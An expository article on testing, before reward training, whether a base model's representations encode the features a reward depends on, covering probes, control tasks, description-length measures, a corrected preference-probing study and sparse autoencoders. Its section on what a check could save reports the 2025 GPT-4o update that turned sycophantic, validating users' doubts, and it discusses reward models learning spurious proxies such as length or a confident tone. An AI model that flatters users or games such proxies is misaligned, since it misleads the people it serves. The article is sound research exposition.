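# Testing whether pretrained representations already encode the features a reward depends on

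## What is being tested, and why before training?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a reply and returns one number, the reward, which estimates how good the reply is. To train a chatbot, developers have it write replies, score them with the reward model, and use a training algorithm to make the high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) because the reward model learns to score replies from people's choices between them.

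Developers usually build a reward model by retraining an existing language model to give scores, so much of what the reward model can tell apart comes from earlier training that had nothing to do with rewards. They can therefore test, before collecting any preferences, whether the existing model already represents the things the reward should depend on, such as whether a reply is true. An advance check is any test of this kind made on the existing model before reward training begins.

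### From next-word prediction to a score

A language model gets most of its abilities in pretraining. It predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a stretch of text, and an optimizer adjusts its weights to make the actual next token more probable. This trains the model to continue text, which is different from answering questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prompts the pretrained Llama 3.1 405B with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, which shows that it has the fact, but then continues with governors, executive orders and stray web text instead of responding like an assistant.

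As the network processes a text, each layer computes a vector of numbers for every token. The vector at a given layer is the model's representation of the input, and at the last token it can contain information from all the earlier tokens. A feature is a property of the input, such as "this reply is in French" or "this reply is honest", that the representation may or may not encode.

A reward model is built by fine-tuning, which means training a pretrained model further on a narrower task. The starting model, called the base model, has often already been post-trained, or tuned to follow instructions. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), for instance, starts its reward model from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a post-trained model with 72 billion parameters. *Llama 2* (2023) gives a reason for such a choice: a reward model that starts from the chat model has the same knowledge as the chat model, whereas a mismatch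 could lead the reward model to give made-up facts high scores.

The surgery itself is small. Developers remove the layer that outputs next-token probabilities and put in its place a scalar head, a linear layer with a single output. Write $x$ for a prompt and reply taken together, and $h(x)$ for the representation at the last token of the final layer. Then the reward is

$$r(x) = v \cdot h(x) + b,$$

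where $v$ is a vector of weights and $b$ a constant.

The training data are pairs of replies to the same prompt, with a label for the one that a person preferred. To turn pairs into a training signal, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcomes of paired comparisons. It sets the probability that $x^+$ beats $x^-$ at

$$P(x^+ \succ x^-) = \frac{e^{r(x^+)}}{e^{r(x^+)} + e^{r(x^-)}} = \sigma\big(r(x^+) - r(x^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

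If two replies have equal scores, each has a probability of one half of being chosen; a reply that leads by 2 points has a probability of 0.88. Training minimizes the loss $-\log \sigma(r(x^+) - r(x^-))$, averaged over all pairs, where $x^+$ is the reply that the person chose and $x^-$ is the other. If the chosen reply leads by 2, the loss is 0.13; if it trails by 2, the loss is 2.13, and the optimizer strongly pushes its score up relative to the other reply's. Adding ten points to every reply's score changes nothing because the loss depends only on differences. This is one reason why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes a reward model as a proxy trained from comparisons rather than a measuring device with an absolute scale.

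The same textbook describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences. In the difference, the head's constant $b$ cancels, leaving a score gap of $v \cdot (h(x^+) - h(x^-))$. If the rest of the network stayed frozen, training would only search for a direction in representation space along which preferred replies lie further out than rejected ones. Whether such a direction exists is a property of the base model. In practice, developers usually update the whole network, which also changes $h$, but they tend to train lightly. *Nemotron-Cascade* made a single pass over its pairs at a low learning rate and found that longer training did not help. Lambert describes a view that post-training mostly draws out what pretraining has already put into a model, and he thinks it holds better for light recipes than for the heavy reinforcement learning behind frontier models. Reward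 training looks like a light recipe, and checking the base model in advance relies on the assumption that this training mostly draws out what is already there.

### The intended reward, and an example

People who commission a reward model normally have some properties of replies in mind. Call them $f_1, \dots, f_k$ and write the intended reward as

$$r^*(x) = g\big(f_1(x), \dots, f_k(x)\big),$$

where each $f_i$ is a variable that matters to humans (accuracy, safety, tact) and $g$ is the rule that combines them into one score. The simplest $g$ is a weighted sum, the form that *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) takes as its ideal. The trouble, as that paper points out, is that a preference label carries one bit: this reply won. Which property decided the matter, and how much it counted, the training has to infer from many pairs. The labels are also judgments that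 people make under time pressure, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that a labeler may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong.

Take a reward for replies that admit uncertainty when it is warranted. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, spell out the ranking that such a reward should produce. A correct, direct answer comes first, then a correct answer with a hedge, then a wrong answer with a hedge, and last a wrong answer with none. For the question "What is the capital of Australia?" it looks like this:

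| Reply | Correct ($c$) | Admits doubt ($u$) | Confidence fits the answer ($w$) | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra." | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| "I'm not sure, but I think Canberra." | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| "I'm not sure, but I think Sydney." | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Sydney." | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is computed as $r^* = 2c + w$. Correctness is only a proxy for warrant here, since a lucky guess is correct but should have been hedged. The feature $w$ distinguishes this reward from a plain reward for accuracy, so it is the target feature for the test.

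The test should look for the combination of correctness and admitted doubt that the reward depends on, even though each is easier to label on its own. No weighted sum of $c$ and $u$ reproduces the ranking, because the first two rows require a negative weight on $u$ and the last two require a positive one. A base model could therefore encode correctness along one direction and doubt along another, and a scalar head on the frozen representation still could not rank these four replies correctly. If the representation does not already contain the combination, training has to build it.

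The example has two rivals, which are features that accompany the target in the training data but not everywhere. Papers usually call them spurious. One is the presence of hedging words such as "perhaps" or "I think". These often accompany an admission of doubt, but a reply can admit doubt without them ("the sources disagree") or use them only to be polite. The other is length, since hedging and explaining the hedge both add words. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature as spurious if the expected true reward does not depend on it once the prompt and all the other features are held fixed. Both rivals fit this definition. For example, among replies that match in everything else, longer ones are on average no better or worse.

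Suppose the preference pairs come from very hard questions, on which nearly every reply is wrong, and careful labelers always choose a hedged wrong answer over an unhedged one. A reward that tracks $w$, one that counts hedging words, and one that measures length would all fit these data perfectly. A thousand more pairs from the same source would not separate them. Lamparth and colleagues make the general point that no number of comparisons fully determines the reward, so a spurious feature can be indistinguishable from a relevant one. A few easy questions would break the tie, because the reward that counts hedging words would rank "I'm not sure, but I think Canberra" above "Canberra".

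If careless labelers favor a confident tone, the absence of hedging words, rather than their presence, predicts the label, and the reward model learns to give lower scores to answers that express doubt.

### Present, easy to read, used

"Does the base model represent $w$?" runs together three questions with different answers.

A feature $w$ is *present* in the representation if some function, however complicated, could recover it from $h(x)$. If a model is too small to have learned the capital of Australia, its representation doesn't encode whether an answer to that question is correct, so $w$ is missing too. Preference pairs might teach the model this one answer, but they will not give it a general sense of when to hedge. Finding that a feature is present is less informative than finding that it is absent. A representation that stored the raw text letter by letter would contain every feature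 the text determines, but a reward model built on it would still have to learn how to extract them.

A feature can be present in a model's representations but hard to read. For example, a model may correctly complete "The capital of Australia is", yet its representation at the end of someone else's reply may contain no simple signal that "Sydney" was wrong. A scalar head can only use information that lies along a direction, so the natural measure is linear readability, which is how accurately a linear probe predicts the feature on examples it was not trained on. A linear probe is a small classifier trained on frozen representations. A broader notion is extractability, which is how little data and effort a learner needs to detect the feature at all.

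Even if $w$ is perfectly readable, training may give it no weight in the reward if hedging words are just as readable and fit the labels just as well. Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) start from this problem in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, noting that the reward signal doesn't fully determine how the trained model behaves outside its training data. Something other than the data must then determine which feature training uses, and the obvious candidate is which one is easier to read.

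A check before training can directly measure whether a feature is present and readable. It can at best forecast whether the trained model will use the feature, because that use develops only during training. The check also covers only the features that somebody thought to list. This example lists length and hedging words because reward models have mishandled them before. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) and *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) document the problem for expressions of confidence and doubt.

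### What a check could save

Labels are probably the largest expense. Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons for *Llama 2*. Lambert says a small contract for preference data costs around $500,000, with delivery spread over about six weeks, and that millions of dollars' worth of such data likely never gets used in a final model. If the base model lacks the target feature, or if a rival feature is far easier to read, it is better to find out before signing a contract, while there is still time to pick another model or ask for different pairs. The check also needs labels, but they can be cheap. For the running example, a script can take questions with known answers, fill in a right or wrong answer to each, and put a hedge in front of half of the answers.

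Probing also takes much less compute than training reward models. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, trained reward models from forty starting models and searched over ten learning rates for each. That is up to 400 training runs for one kind of reward model, with no starting model larger than about ten billion parameters. They call a search over all the available models extremely expensive. A probe needs one pass of each example through the frozen network, plus a regression that runs on a laptop.

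A reward can also fail after a model's release. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model of ChatGPT, and three days later began to withdraw the update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version catered to users to the point of validating their doubts and fueling their anger. The company traced part of the problem to a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It said, as quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, that this weakened the main signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It is far from clear that probing the base model's representations would have given warning, because the fault lay at least partly in the mix of reward signals, which such a probe does not measure. The case does show the harm that can result when a developer learns about a rival feature from the public.

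### Three things "success" can mean

To say that a check predicts success, one has to say what success is, and researchers use at least three measures.

The measure that takes the least work is accuracy on held-out pairs, which is the share of comparisons set aside from the same collection in which the reward model gives the preferred reply the higher score. Meta's developers set aside 1,000 examples from every batch for this. The ceiling is well below 100 percent because people disagree about which reply is better. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, reports that its labelers agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time. Held-out accuracy also can't distinguish the intended reward from another that ranks the pairs the same way, so in the example with the hard questions, the reward that counts hedging words gets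 a perfect score.

A harder measure is accuracy under a changed distribution, on pairs that differ from the training data in topic, in the model that wrote the replies, or in how the features occur together. In the running example, easy questions would provide such a change. Ordinary training also causes one, because each round alters the chatbot's replies. *Llama 2* reports gathering new preferences before each round because a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly on replies unlike those it was trained on.

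What developers finally care about is the behavior of a policy trained on the reward, the policy being the model that writes the replies. Such training usually includes a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, and its ideal result has a simple form:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(\text{reply}) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(\text{reply}) \cdot e^{r/\beta},$$

where $\pi$ is the probability of writing a given reply to a given prompt and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Here the size of a score gap matters as well as its sign. Two reward models may both put "Canberra" above "Sydney", one by 1 point and the other by 4. With $\beta = 1$ the first multiplies the odds of the better reply by 2.7 and the second by 55, though their accuracy on pairs is identical.

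Training a policy also changes which replies the reward model has to score. If hedging words bring reward, the policy will produce more of them than any labeler saw, on easy questions as well as hard ones, and the original comparison pairs won't show this. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed evaluation set can distinguish a real repair of a biased reward from one that shifts the bias onto another feature, even if the evaluator knows the true reward of every reply in the set. But training a policy just to evaluate a reward model is expensive, and Ahrabian and colleagues explain that researchers adopted benchmarks of fixed comparisons to avoid doing so.

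## How does a probe show that a feature is there?

When a probe predicts a feature well on new examples, either the base model's frozen representations already encoded the feature in a usable form, or the probe learned to compute it during its own training. Most of the difficulty in probing is telling which of these happened.

### A linear probe, step by step

In the running example, the feature $w$ is whether a reply's confidence fits its answer. To create labeled examples, a script writes all four kinds of reply to each of 2,000 questions. Half of the 8,000 replies have $w = 1$. The developer then divides the questions, rather than the replies, into a training set and a test set, so that the probe is tested only on questions that were not used to train it.

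The developer runs each reply through the frozen model and saves one vector for it. This requires choosing a layer and deciding how to get one vector from the reply's tokens. A reward head reads the last token's vector at the final layer, so a probe there comes closest to what the head would get. But a feature may be easier to read some layers earlier, so it's worth trying several. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) tests four ways to get one vector from the tokens: the last token's vector, the average over all tokens, the largest value in each dimension, and a weighted sum.

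The choice of which tokens to score can affect a probe's accuracy. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared reading the last token with scoring every token and keeping the highest score. Scoring every token did worse in all six comparisons and lost up to 0.10 AUROC on truthfulness. (AUROC is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) The directions came from last tokens, so the result is mainly evidence against fitting a probe at one position and reading it at another.

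Now comes the probe itself, usually a logistic regression. It sets

$$P(w = 1 \mid h) = \sigma(\theta \cdot h + b)$$

and looks for the weights $\theta$ and the constant $b$ that minimize

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(w_i \mid h_i) + \alpha \lVert \theta \rVert^2 .$$

The first term is small when the probe gives high probability to the true labels. The second keeps the weights small, which matters because representations have thousands of dimensions, and a linear probe with more dimensions than examples can usually fit any labels, even random ones. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) had 784 items and 2,048 dimensions, so it first reduced each representation to the 16 directions along which the data vary most. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) applied the penalized formula to last-token representations from base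 models such as Llama 3.1 8B, and chose $\alpha$ on a separate development set.

The last step is to score the probe on the test set. Trying many layers, tokens and penalties and then reporting the best test score would inflate the result. To avoid this, *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026) chooses the settings by cross-validation, then scores only the winning probe on a separate split. Its probes detected security flaws in Python code with 72 to 77 percent accuracy, while the same models got 49 to 52 percent when asked for a yes or no. That gap is a good reason to probe a model instead of just asking it. To check how much the score depends on luck, *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) redraws the training and test prompts eight times, refits the probe each time, and reports the spread of scores along with the score that guessing would get.

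The score a probe needs to show that a feature is there depends on the feature. For $w$, guessing gets 50 percent, but even 75 percent would not show that the representation encodes the combination, because a linear rule over correctness and admitted doubt alone can sort three of the four kinds of reply correctly.

### What a high score can hide

A more powerful probe, one with a hidden layer, could compute $w$ from correctness and doubt by itself, so it could score well past 75 percent and close to 100. The developer would then wrongly conclude that a scalar head could read $w$ directly.

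In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much a probe can learn on its own. They probed ELMo, a language model from 2018, for parts of speech, then gave the same probes a control task in which each word in the vocabulary has a random tag that stays the same wherever the word occurs. No rule of language links "dog" to its random tag, so a probe can succeed only by memorizing each word's tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the control task.

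| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Parts of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The hidden layer raised accuracy by a tenth of a point on the real task and by more than twenty points on the random one. Shrinking it from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy on the real task. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain probes, did not reliably improve selectivity.

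Hewitt and Liang also ran ELMo's word vectors through a network with random, untrained weights. A linear probe on the output reached 96.3 percent accuracy, compared with 96.6 percent on ELMo's trained second layer. The random layers change the word vectors but preserve enough information to identify each word, so a probe can still learn the word's usual tag. Selectivity differed much more, at 20.6 for the random network and 31.4 for ELMo's second layer.

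Probes on untrained networks also do well on features other than grammar. In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025), they predicted every chemical property of a molecule almost as well as probes on the trained network. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), which probes the small language model Pythia-70M for memorized text, got about three fifths of its average effect from a randomly initialized copy. But the random copy's signal peaked at the first layer and was gone by the sixth, while the trained model's peaked at the fourth, so it makes sense to compare the two layer by layer. A single random copy may not be enough for this comparison. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), which tests models of brain recordings, scores from two random copies differed by 0.03 on average and by 0.115 in the worst case.

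If a simple count of words predicts the label, the probe may be reading vocabulary. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal* therefore counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only to the extent that it beats both the most common label and a classifier trained on the text alone. By this standard, the evidence is weak for sycophancy, a feature that reward designers care about. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found that a word-count classifier came within 0.01 to 0.03 AUROC of the probe on Gemma 3 12B, and within 0.03 to 0.08 on Llama 3.1 8B (both post-trained). The evidence is stronger for sentiment. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), the representations scored 0.97 and word counts 0.83, because counting words cannot handle phrases like "not bad". In the running example, the script's balance rules out the obvious alternative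 explanations. Hedging words are equally common in replies with $w = 1$ and $w = 0$, so counting them does not help predict $w$.

Control tasks must be adapted for whole replies because replies, unlike words, rarely repeat. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shows one way to do this. Its probes predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning will help the model answer directly. Their likely shortcut is a state's position in the reasoning, so one control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The probes beat the shuffled version by 0.26 to 0.28 AUROC on average. For $w$, a developer could give each hedging phrase a random label and measure how well the probe reproduces it.

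*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether selectivity is a reliable way to judge probes. The prompt-based probe it proposes scored 74.5 percent on a control task, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper attributes this conflict to the assumption that representations contain no information about the random labels. The objection fits how control tasks work in practice, because the random label depends on the word's identity, which representations do encode.

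### Counting bits instead of errors

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, instead score a probe by how many bits it takes to send the labels using it. In their setup, Alice has the representations and their labels, Bob has only the representations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that gives the true label probability $p$, sending that label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is 1 bit at $p = 0.5$, 0.15 bits at 0.9 and 3.3 bits at 0.1.

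Bob needs the probe too, and the online code gets it to him without sending any weights. Alice sends a first block of labels at full price. Both then train the same probe on that block and use it to encode the next one, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue to the end. With $n$ examples, $K$ possible labels and blocks that end at $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$, the total is

$$L^{\text{online}} = t_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{j=2}^{S} \; \sum_{m=t_{j-1}+1}^{t_j} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_{j-1}(y_m \mid h_m)},$$

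where $q_{j-1}(y_m \mid h_m)$ is the probability that the probe trained on the first $t_{j-1}$ examples gives to the true label of example $m$. A feature that the probe picks up from a few examples is cheap from early on.

Here is a worked example with invented numbers. A developer has 1,600 replies and two yes-or-no features, the presence of hedging words and $w$.

| Labels sent | Examples the probe has trained on | Hedging words: bits per label | Total | $w$: bits per label | Total |
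|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0 | 1.00 | 100 | 1.00 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 0.40 | 40 | 0.95 | 95 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 0.25 | 50 | 0.80 | 160 |
| 401–800 | 400 | 0.20 | 80 | 0.50 | 200 |
| 801–1,600 | 800 | 0.20 | 160 | 0.20 | 160 |
| All | | | **430** | | **715** |

By the last block, both probes are right about 97 percent of the time, so their final accuracy doesn't distinguish them. The code length is 715 bits for $w$ and 430 for the other feature, compared with 1,600 without a probe. Both features are readable, but a probe needs more examples to find $w$.

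In Voita and Titov's real data, a probe on ELMo's context-free word vectors was more accurate on the random control tags (96.3 percent) than on true parts of speech (93.7 percent), but the code for the random tags was much longer (302 kilobits against 173). Across ten probe designs, accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight, while their code was longer in all ten. On parts of speech, trained and untrained networks had similar accuracy (97.8 and 95.7 percent) but different code lengths (192 and 294 kilobits). A second kind of code, which directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, gave similar results.

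Description length depends on the number of examples it covers, so the ranking of two representations can reverse as the dataset grows. In *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) compare a representation that holds a noisy copy of the label with one that holds raw bits from which a rule gives the label exactly. A probe can use the noisy copy right away, but its accuracy never improves. It needs many examples to learn the rule, after which it makes no mistakes. Accuracy and description length therefore both favor the noisy copy on a small dataset and the raw bits on a large one. Whitney and colleagues propose fixing a target loss in advance and counting only the bits above it.

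Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, take the total description length and subtract the bits the final model would still need to encode the labels of new examples. They developed the measure for fine-tuning, but it also works for a probe. If both probes in the table end at 0.2 bits per label on new data, we subtract $1{,}600 \times 0.2 = 320$ bits, which leaves 110 for hedging words and 395 for $w$. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves that a closely related difference is an upper limit on the description length of the trained weights, so the remainder can be read as a rough measure of how much the probe had to learn. A small remainder can mislead by itself, however, because random labels also leave almost nothing when the final model predicts them no better than the first one did.

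Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, reach a similar penalty by a Bayesian route. They score a representation together with a type of probe $P$ by the evidence,

$$p(y \mid h, P) = \int p(y \mid f)\, p(f \mid h, P)\, df,$$

which is the probability of the actual labels $y$, averaged over every set of outputs $f$ that such a probe could produce, weighted by how plausible each was before training. A very flexible probe spreads its bets over many possible labelings and so puts little on the right one. Each representation gets the probe that suits it best. Over 28 tasks, random representations never beat pretrained ones. Immer and colleagues also found that linear probes can overfit without enough of a penalty, and that on tasks about single words a hidden layer usually gave higher evidence. They conclude that nobody should choose linear probes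 just for being simple. For rewards there is a better reason to choose them, which is that the scalar head is linear too.

None of these calculations can fix a bad dataset. In *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023) examined 17 commonly used probing datasets and found that many test items also occur in the training data, always with the same label. In one part-of-speech dataset, a lookup table could label 98 percent of the test items. After they removed such items, a plain linear probe scored 82 percent on BERT, a pretrained language model, and 17 percent on a copy with random weights, so much of the puzzle about random networks came from the test sets. They argue that description-length probes are not inherently better and may be unnecessary on large datasets. They did not measure how repeated items change a code length, but repeats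 could shorten it, because a probe that has memorized items from an earlier block needs almost no bits to send their labels when they recur in a later one.

### Reading human preference from a frozen model

Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, probed for human preference, which is much closer to a reward than parts of speech are. The study's three versions are an unusually complete record of how such a measurement can go wrong.

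The model is Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a post-trained model that runs the same 48 layers four times for every token. The data come from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of conversations in which a person chose between two final replies. Kirin's linear probe averages each text's representations over tokens and fits a logistic regression to the difference between the two averages, so it is a reward model in which only the head learns. A second readout, the evaluator, is a network with 4.7 million weights that takes both replies and gives a positive score if it favors the first.

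Version 1 reported that the evaluator picked the preferred reply 95.2 percent of the time and the linear probe 84.5 percent. Version 3, from November 2026, reported 64.7 and 61.5 percent.

The evaluator's problem was the order of the replies. Kirin had trained it with the order shuffled but tested it with the preferred reply always first. Any score $s(A,B)$ splits into two parts:

$$s(A,B) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[s(A,B) - s(B,A)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[s(A,B) + s(B,A)\big].$$

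The first part changes sign when the replies are swapped, so it reflects their content, while the second part stays the same and reflects only their order. In the checkpoint that version 1 reported, the order part averaged +1.26 and was typically larger than the content part. A rerun of the old test gave 94.9 percent accuracy with the preferred reply first and 19.2 percent with it second. In three quarters of the pairs, the evaluator picked whichever reply came first. Scoring both orders and keeping only the content part gives 64.7 percent accuracy.

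Kirin had checked for this in version 1 by swapping 100 pairs and confirming that the scores moved in opposite directions (a correlation of −0.94). But the problem was a constant added to every score, which doesn't change a correlation. The constant also distorted version 1's accuracy, which peaked after the second pass over the data and then collapsed. Kirin wrongly credited the peak to a well-timed learning-rate schedule. When both orders are scored, accuracy rises slowly from 63.7 to 65.3 percent, with no peak.

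The linear probe's 84.5 percent came from a leak between training and test data. Each pair supplied two rows, the difference $+\Delta$ with label 1 and its mirror image $-\Delta$ with label 0. Kirin had split the data by row, so many test rows were training rows with the sign flipped. If a linear probe with no constant term classifies $+\Delta$ correctly, it must also classify $-\Delta$ correctly. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) builds its preference probe from the same kind of mirrored rows, which is safe only if both rows of a pair stay on the same side of the split.

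The same mistake pushed another of Kirin's probes, which labeled single replies as chosen or rejected, below chance, to 21.75 percent accuracy. Most test replies had their partner in the training set, with the same conversation and the opposite label, so the probe matched the conversation and gave the partner's label. Version 1 presented the low score as a discovery that the model stores preference only as a comparison between replies. With the data split by pair, the probe labels 54.9 percent of replies correctly, and ranking pairs by its scores is about as accurate as using the other linear probe.

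Version 2 fixed the leak but underestimated the probe's accuracy, at 56.5 percent. It cut long conversations to their first 384 tokens, but the two texts in a pair differ only in the final reply. The cut removed everything that differed in 615 of the 8,000 test pairs, and another 34 pairs were identical to begin with. All 649 pairs scored exactly zero, which counted as an error. Giving ties half credit raises the accuracy to 60.6 percent, and version 3 also keeps the end of each conversation instead of the beginning.

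The corrected probe is right in about six pairs out of ten. Picking the longer reply is right in 51.8 percent of pairs, picking the reply whose representation has the larger norm in 52.9 percent, and a regression on both length and norm also in 52.9 percent. The probe clearly uses information beyond length and norm. We don't know how much of that information is vocabulary, which these comparisons don't test, and the sycophancy results show how well word counts can predict labels. The highest achievable accuracy is also uncertain because the human labels are noisy.

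Kirin then tested whether reading both replies together helps. A small nonlinear network that scores each reply separately got 64.9 percent, and one that reads both got 65.6. The 0.7-point difference has a 95 percent interval from 0.0 to 1.4, and Kirin calls it unresolved. If the true difference is that small, a reward model loses little by scoring replies one at a time.

These results all come from one model family and one dataset, and the main ones are for a post-trained model. The only figures for the base model come from version 2's protocol, which had a truncation error. Under that protocol, the base model gave 55.5 percent and the post-trained model 56.5 percent, a difference that Kirin could not distinguish from zero, so most of the weak preference signal was apparently there before post-training.

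## What do concept-based methods and sparse features add?

A linear probe tests for one feature that somebody has named and labeled. Concept-based methods also start from named features, but they measure how an output depends on them. Sparse autoencoders break representations into thousands of parts without any labels, and people work out afterwards what each part stands for. That could help advance checks find rival features that nobody has thought to probe for.

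### Features that already have a name

A concept activation vector is the direction that a linear probe finds, which is the probe's weight vector $\theta$ scaled to length one. What the method adds is a sensitivity test. For a reward $r$, the sensitivity on input $x$ is

$$S(x) = \nabla_h r(x) \cdot \frac{\theta}{\lVert \theta \rVert},$$

the rate at which the reward rises as the representation moves in the concept's direction. The usual summary is the share of inputs for which $S$ is positive. A careful user also repeats the test with random examples in place of the concept, to see what share comes up by chance.

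At the final layer of a reward model, the gradient is the head's weight vector $v$, so the sensitivity is the same for every reply. At earlier layers, the sensitivity can vary between replies. The test needs a reward at any layer, so it can't be run before reward training. A check done before then can use only the concept direction, which is an ordinary probe.

Concept bottlenecks suit an advance check better. A bottleneck predicts several named features from the representation and computes its output from those predictions alone:

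$$r(x) = \sum_i a_i \hat f_i(x).$$

A developer can train the predictors on a frozen base model and then look for weights $a_i$ that give the intended ranking. This tests both whether each feature is readable and whether the list of features is complete. In the running example, a bottleneck with only correctness and admitted doubt fails however well it predicts them, because no weighted sum of the two gives the right order. Adding $w$ to the list fixes this. The method requires labels for every feature on the list.

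ArmoRM, a reward model based on Llama 3 8B, comes close to this design. It has 19 linear heads with labels such as "helpfulness" and "verbosity", and a small network that weights them according to the prompt. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) explains that models of this kind train their heads on the hidden states of a finished reward model. ArmoRM's heads therefore can't serve as a check before reward training, but they show how hard it is to tell whether a head measures the quality it is named after.

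On 800 pairs from HH-RLHF, the collection that Kirin probed, ArmoRM's verbosity head scores the preferred reply higher in 39 percent of pairs, and its helpfulness head does so in 43 percent. Only one of the 19 heads reaches 65 percent. But this is a poor test of whether the heads match their labels, because people who like short replies will prefer the reply that an accurate verbosity head scores lower. HelpSteer2, which has separate human ratings for five properties, allows a better test because it includes pairs that differ by at least two points in one property and by at most one point in the others. On 200 such pairs for verbosity, the verbosity head matches the human ratings 95 percent of the time. The complexity head goes from 38 percent on HH-RLHF to 86 percent on this test, though on only 35 pairs.

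The helpfulness head improves less. It gets 67 percent on the pairs selected for helpfulness, while four heads with other labels get 71 or 72 percent on the same pairs. With 200 pairs, these gaps could be chance, but the heads may also be measuring much the same thing. The helpfulness and correctness scores correlate at 0.94 across 1,600 replies. A probe for "helpfulness" on a base model could also fail to separate it from related properties, and testing on pairs that differ mainly in one rated property would help to show this.

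### How a sparse autoencoder works

Interpretability researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation, superposition, is that a network represents more features than it has neurons by storing them along overlapping directions. This works as long as only a few features are active at once. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network designed to recover those directions. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used one to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer language model.

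The encoder turns a representation $h$ into a much longer list of activations $z$, one for each latent:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}),$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the representation as a weighted sum of directions, one per latent:

$$\hat h = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i d_i .$$

Training minimizes

$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i .$$

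The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, and the second penalizes each activation in proportion to its size. To see why the second term produces zeros, suppose the other latents leave a component of length $a$ unexplained along the unit direction $d_i$. Latent $i$ then adds $(a - z_i)^2 + \lambda z_i$ to the loss, which is minimized at $z_i = a - \lambda/2$, or at zero if $a$ is smaller than $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.4$, a component of length 0.15 gets no activation and one of length 1 gets 0.8. The penalty therefore removes weak signals and shrinks strong ones. Some newer autoencoders avoid this shrinkage by dropping the penalty and keeping only the $k$ largest activations. The one that Zhang and colleagues use for Llama 3 8B turns 4,096 numbers into 65,536 latents, of which at most 192 are active for any text.

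The training loss doesn't refer to honesty or harm, so researchers have to label the latents afterwards. Zhang and colleagues collected the texts that activate each latent and had GPT-4o describe what they have in common and rate from 1 to 5 how consistent the pattern is. Some of the labels fit loosely. Latent 60427 is labeled "ethical considerations", but one of its example texts is "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." A latent for polite closings would also respond to that text. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that training doesn't guarantee that latents will match the concepts people want.

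Good summary scores for a dictionary aren't conclusive either, because autoencoders trained on networks with random weights can also score well on the common measures of interpretability, much as probes can succeed on such networks.

To test whether a few latents can predict a target feature, a developer ranks the latents by how differently they respond to positive and negative training examples, fits a logistic regression to the top $k$, and raises $k$ until held-out accuracy levels off. If one or two latents predict the feature nearly as well as a probe on the whole representation, the dictionary represents that feature almost directly. If it takes hundreds, the feature may be spread over many latents, or the regression may be relying on other features that correlate with it.

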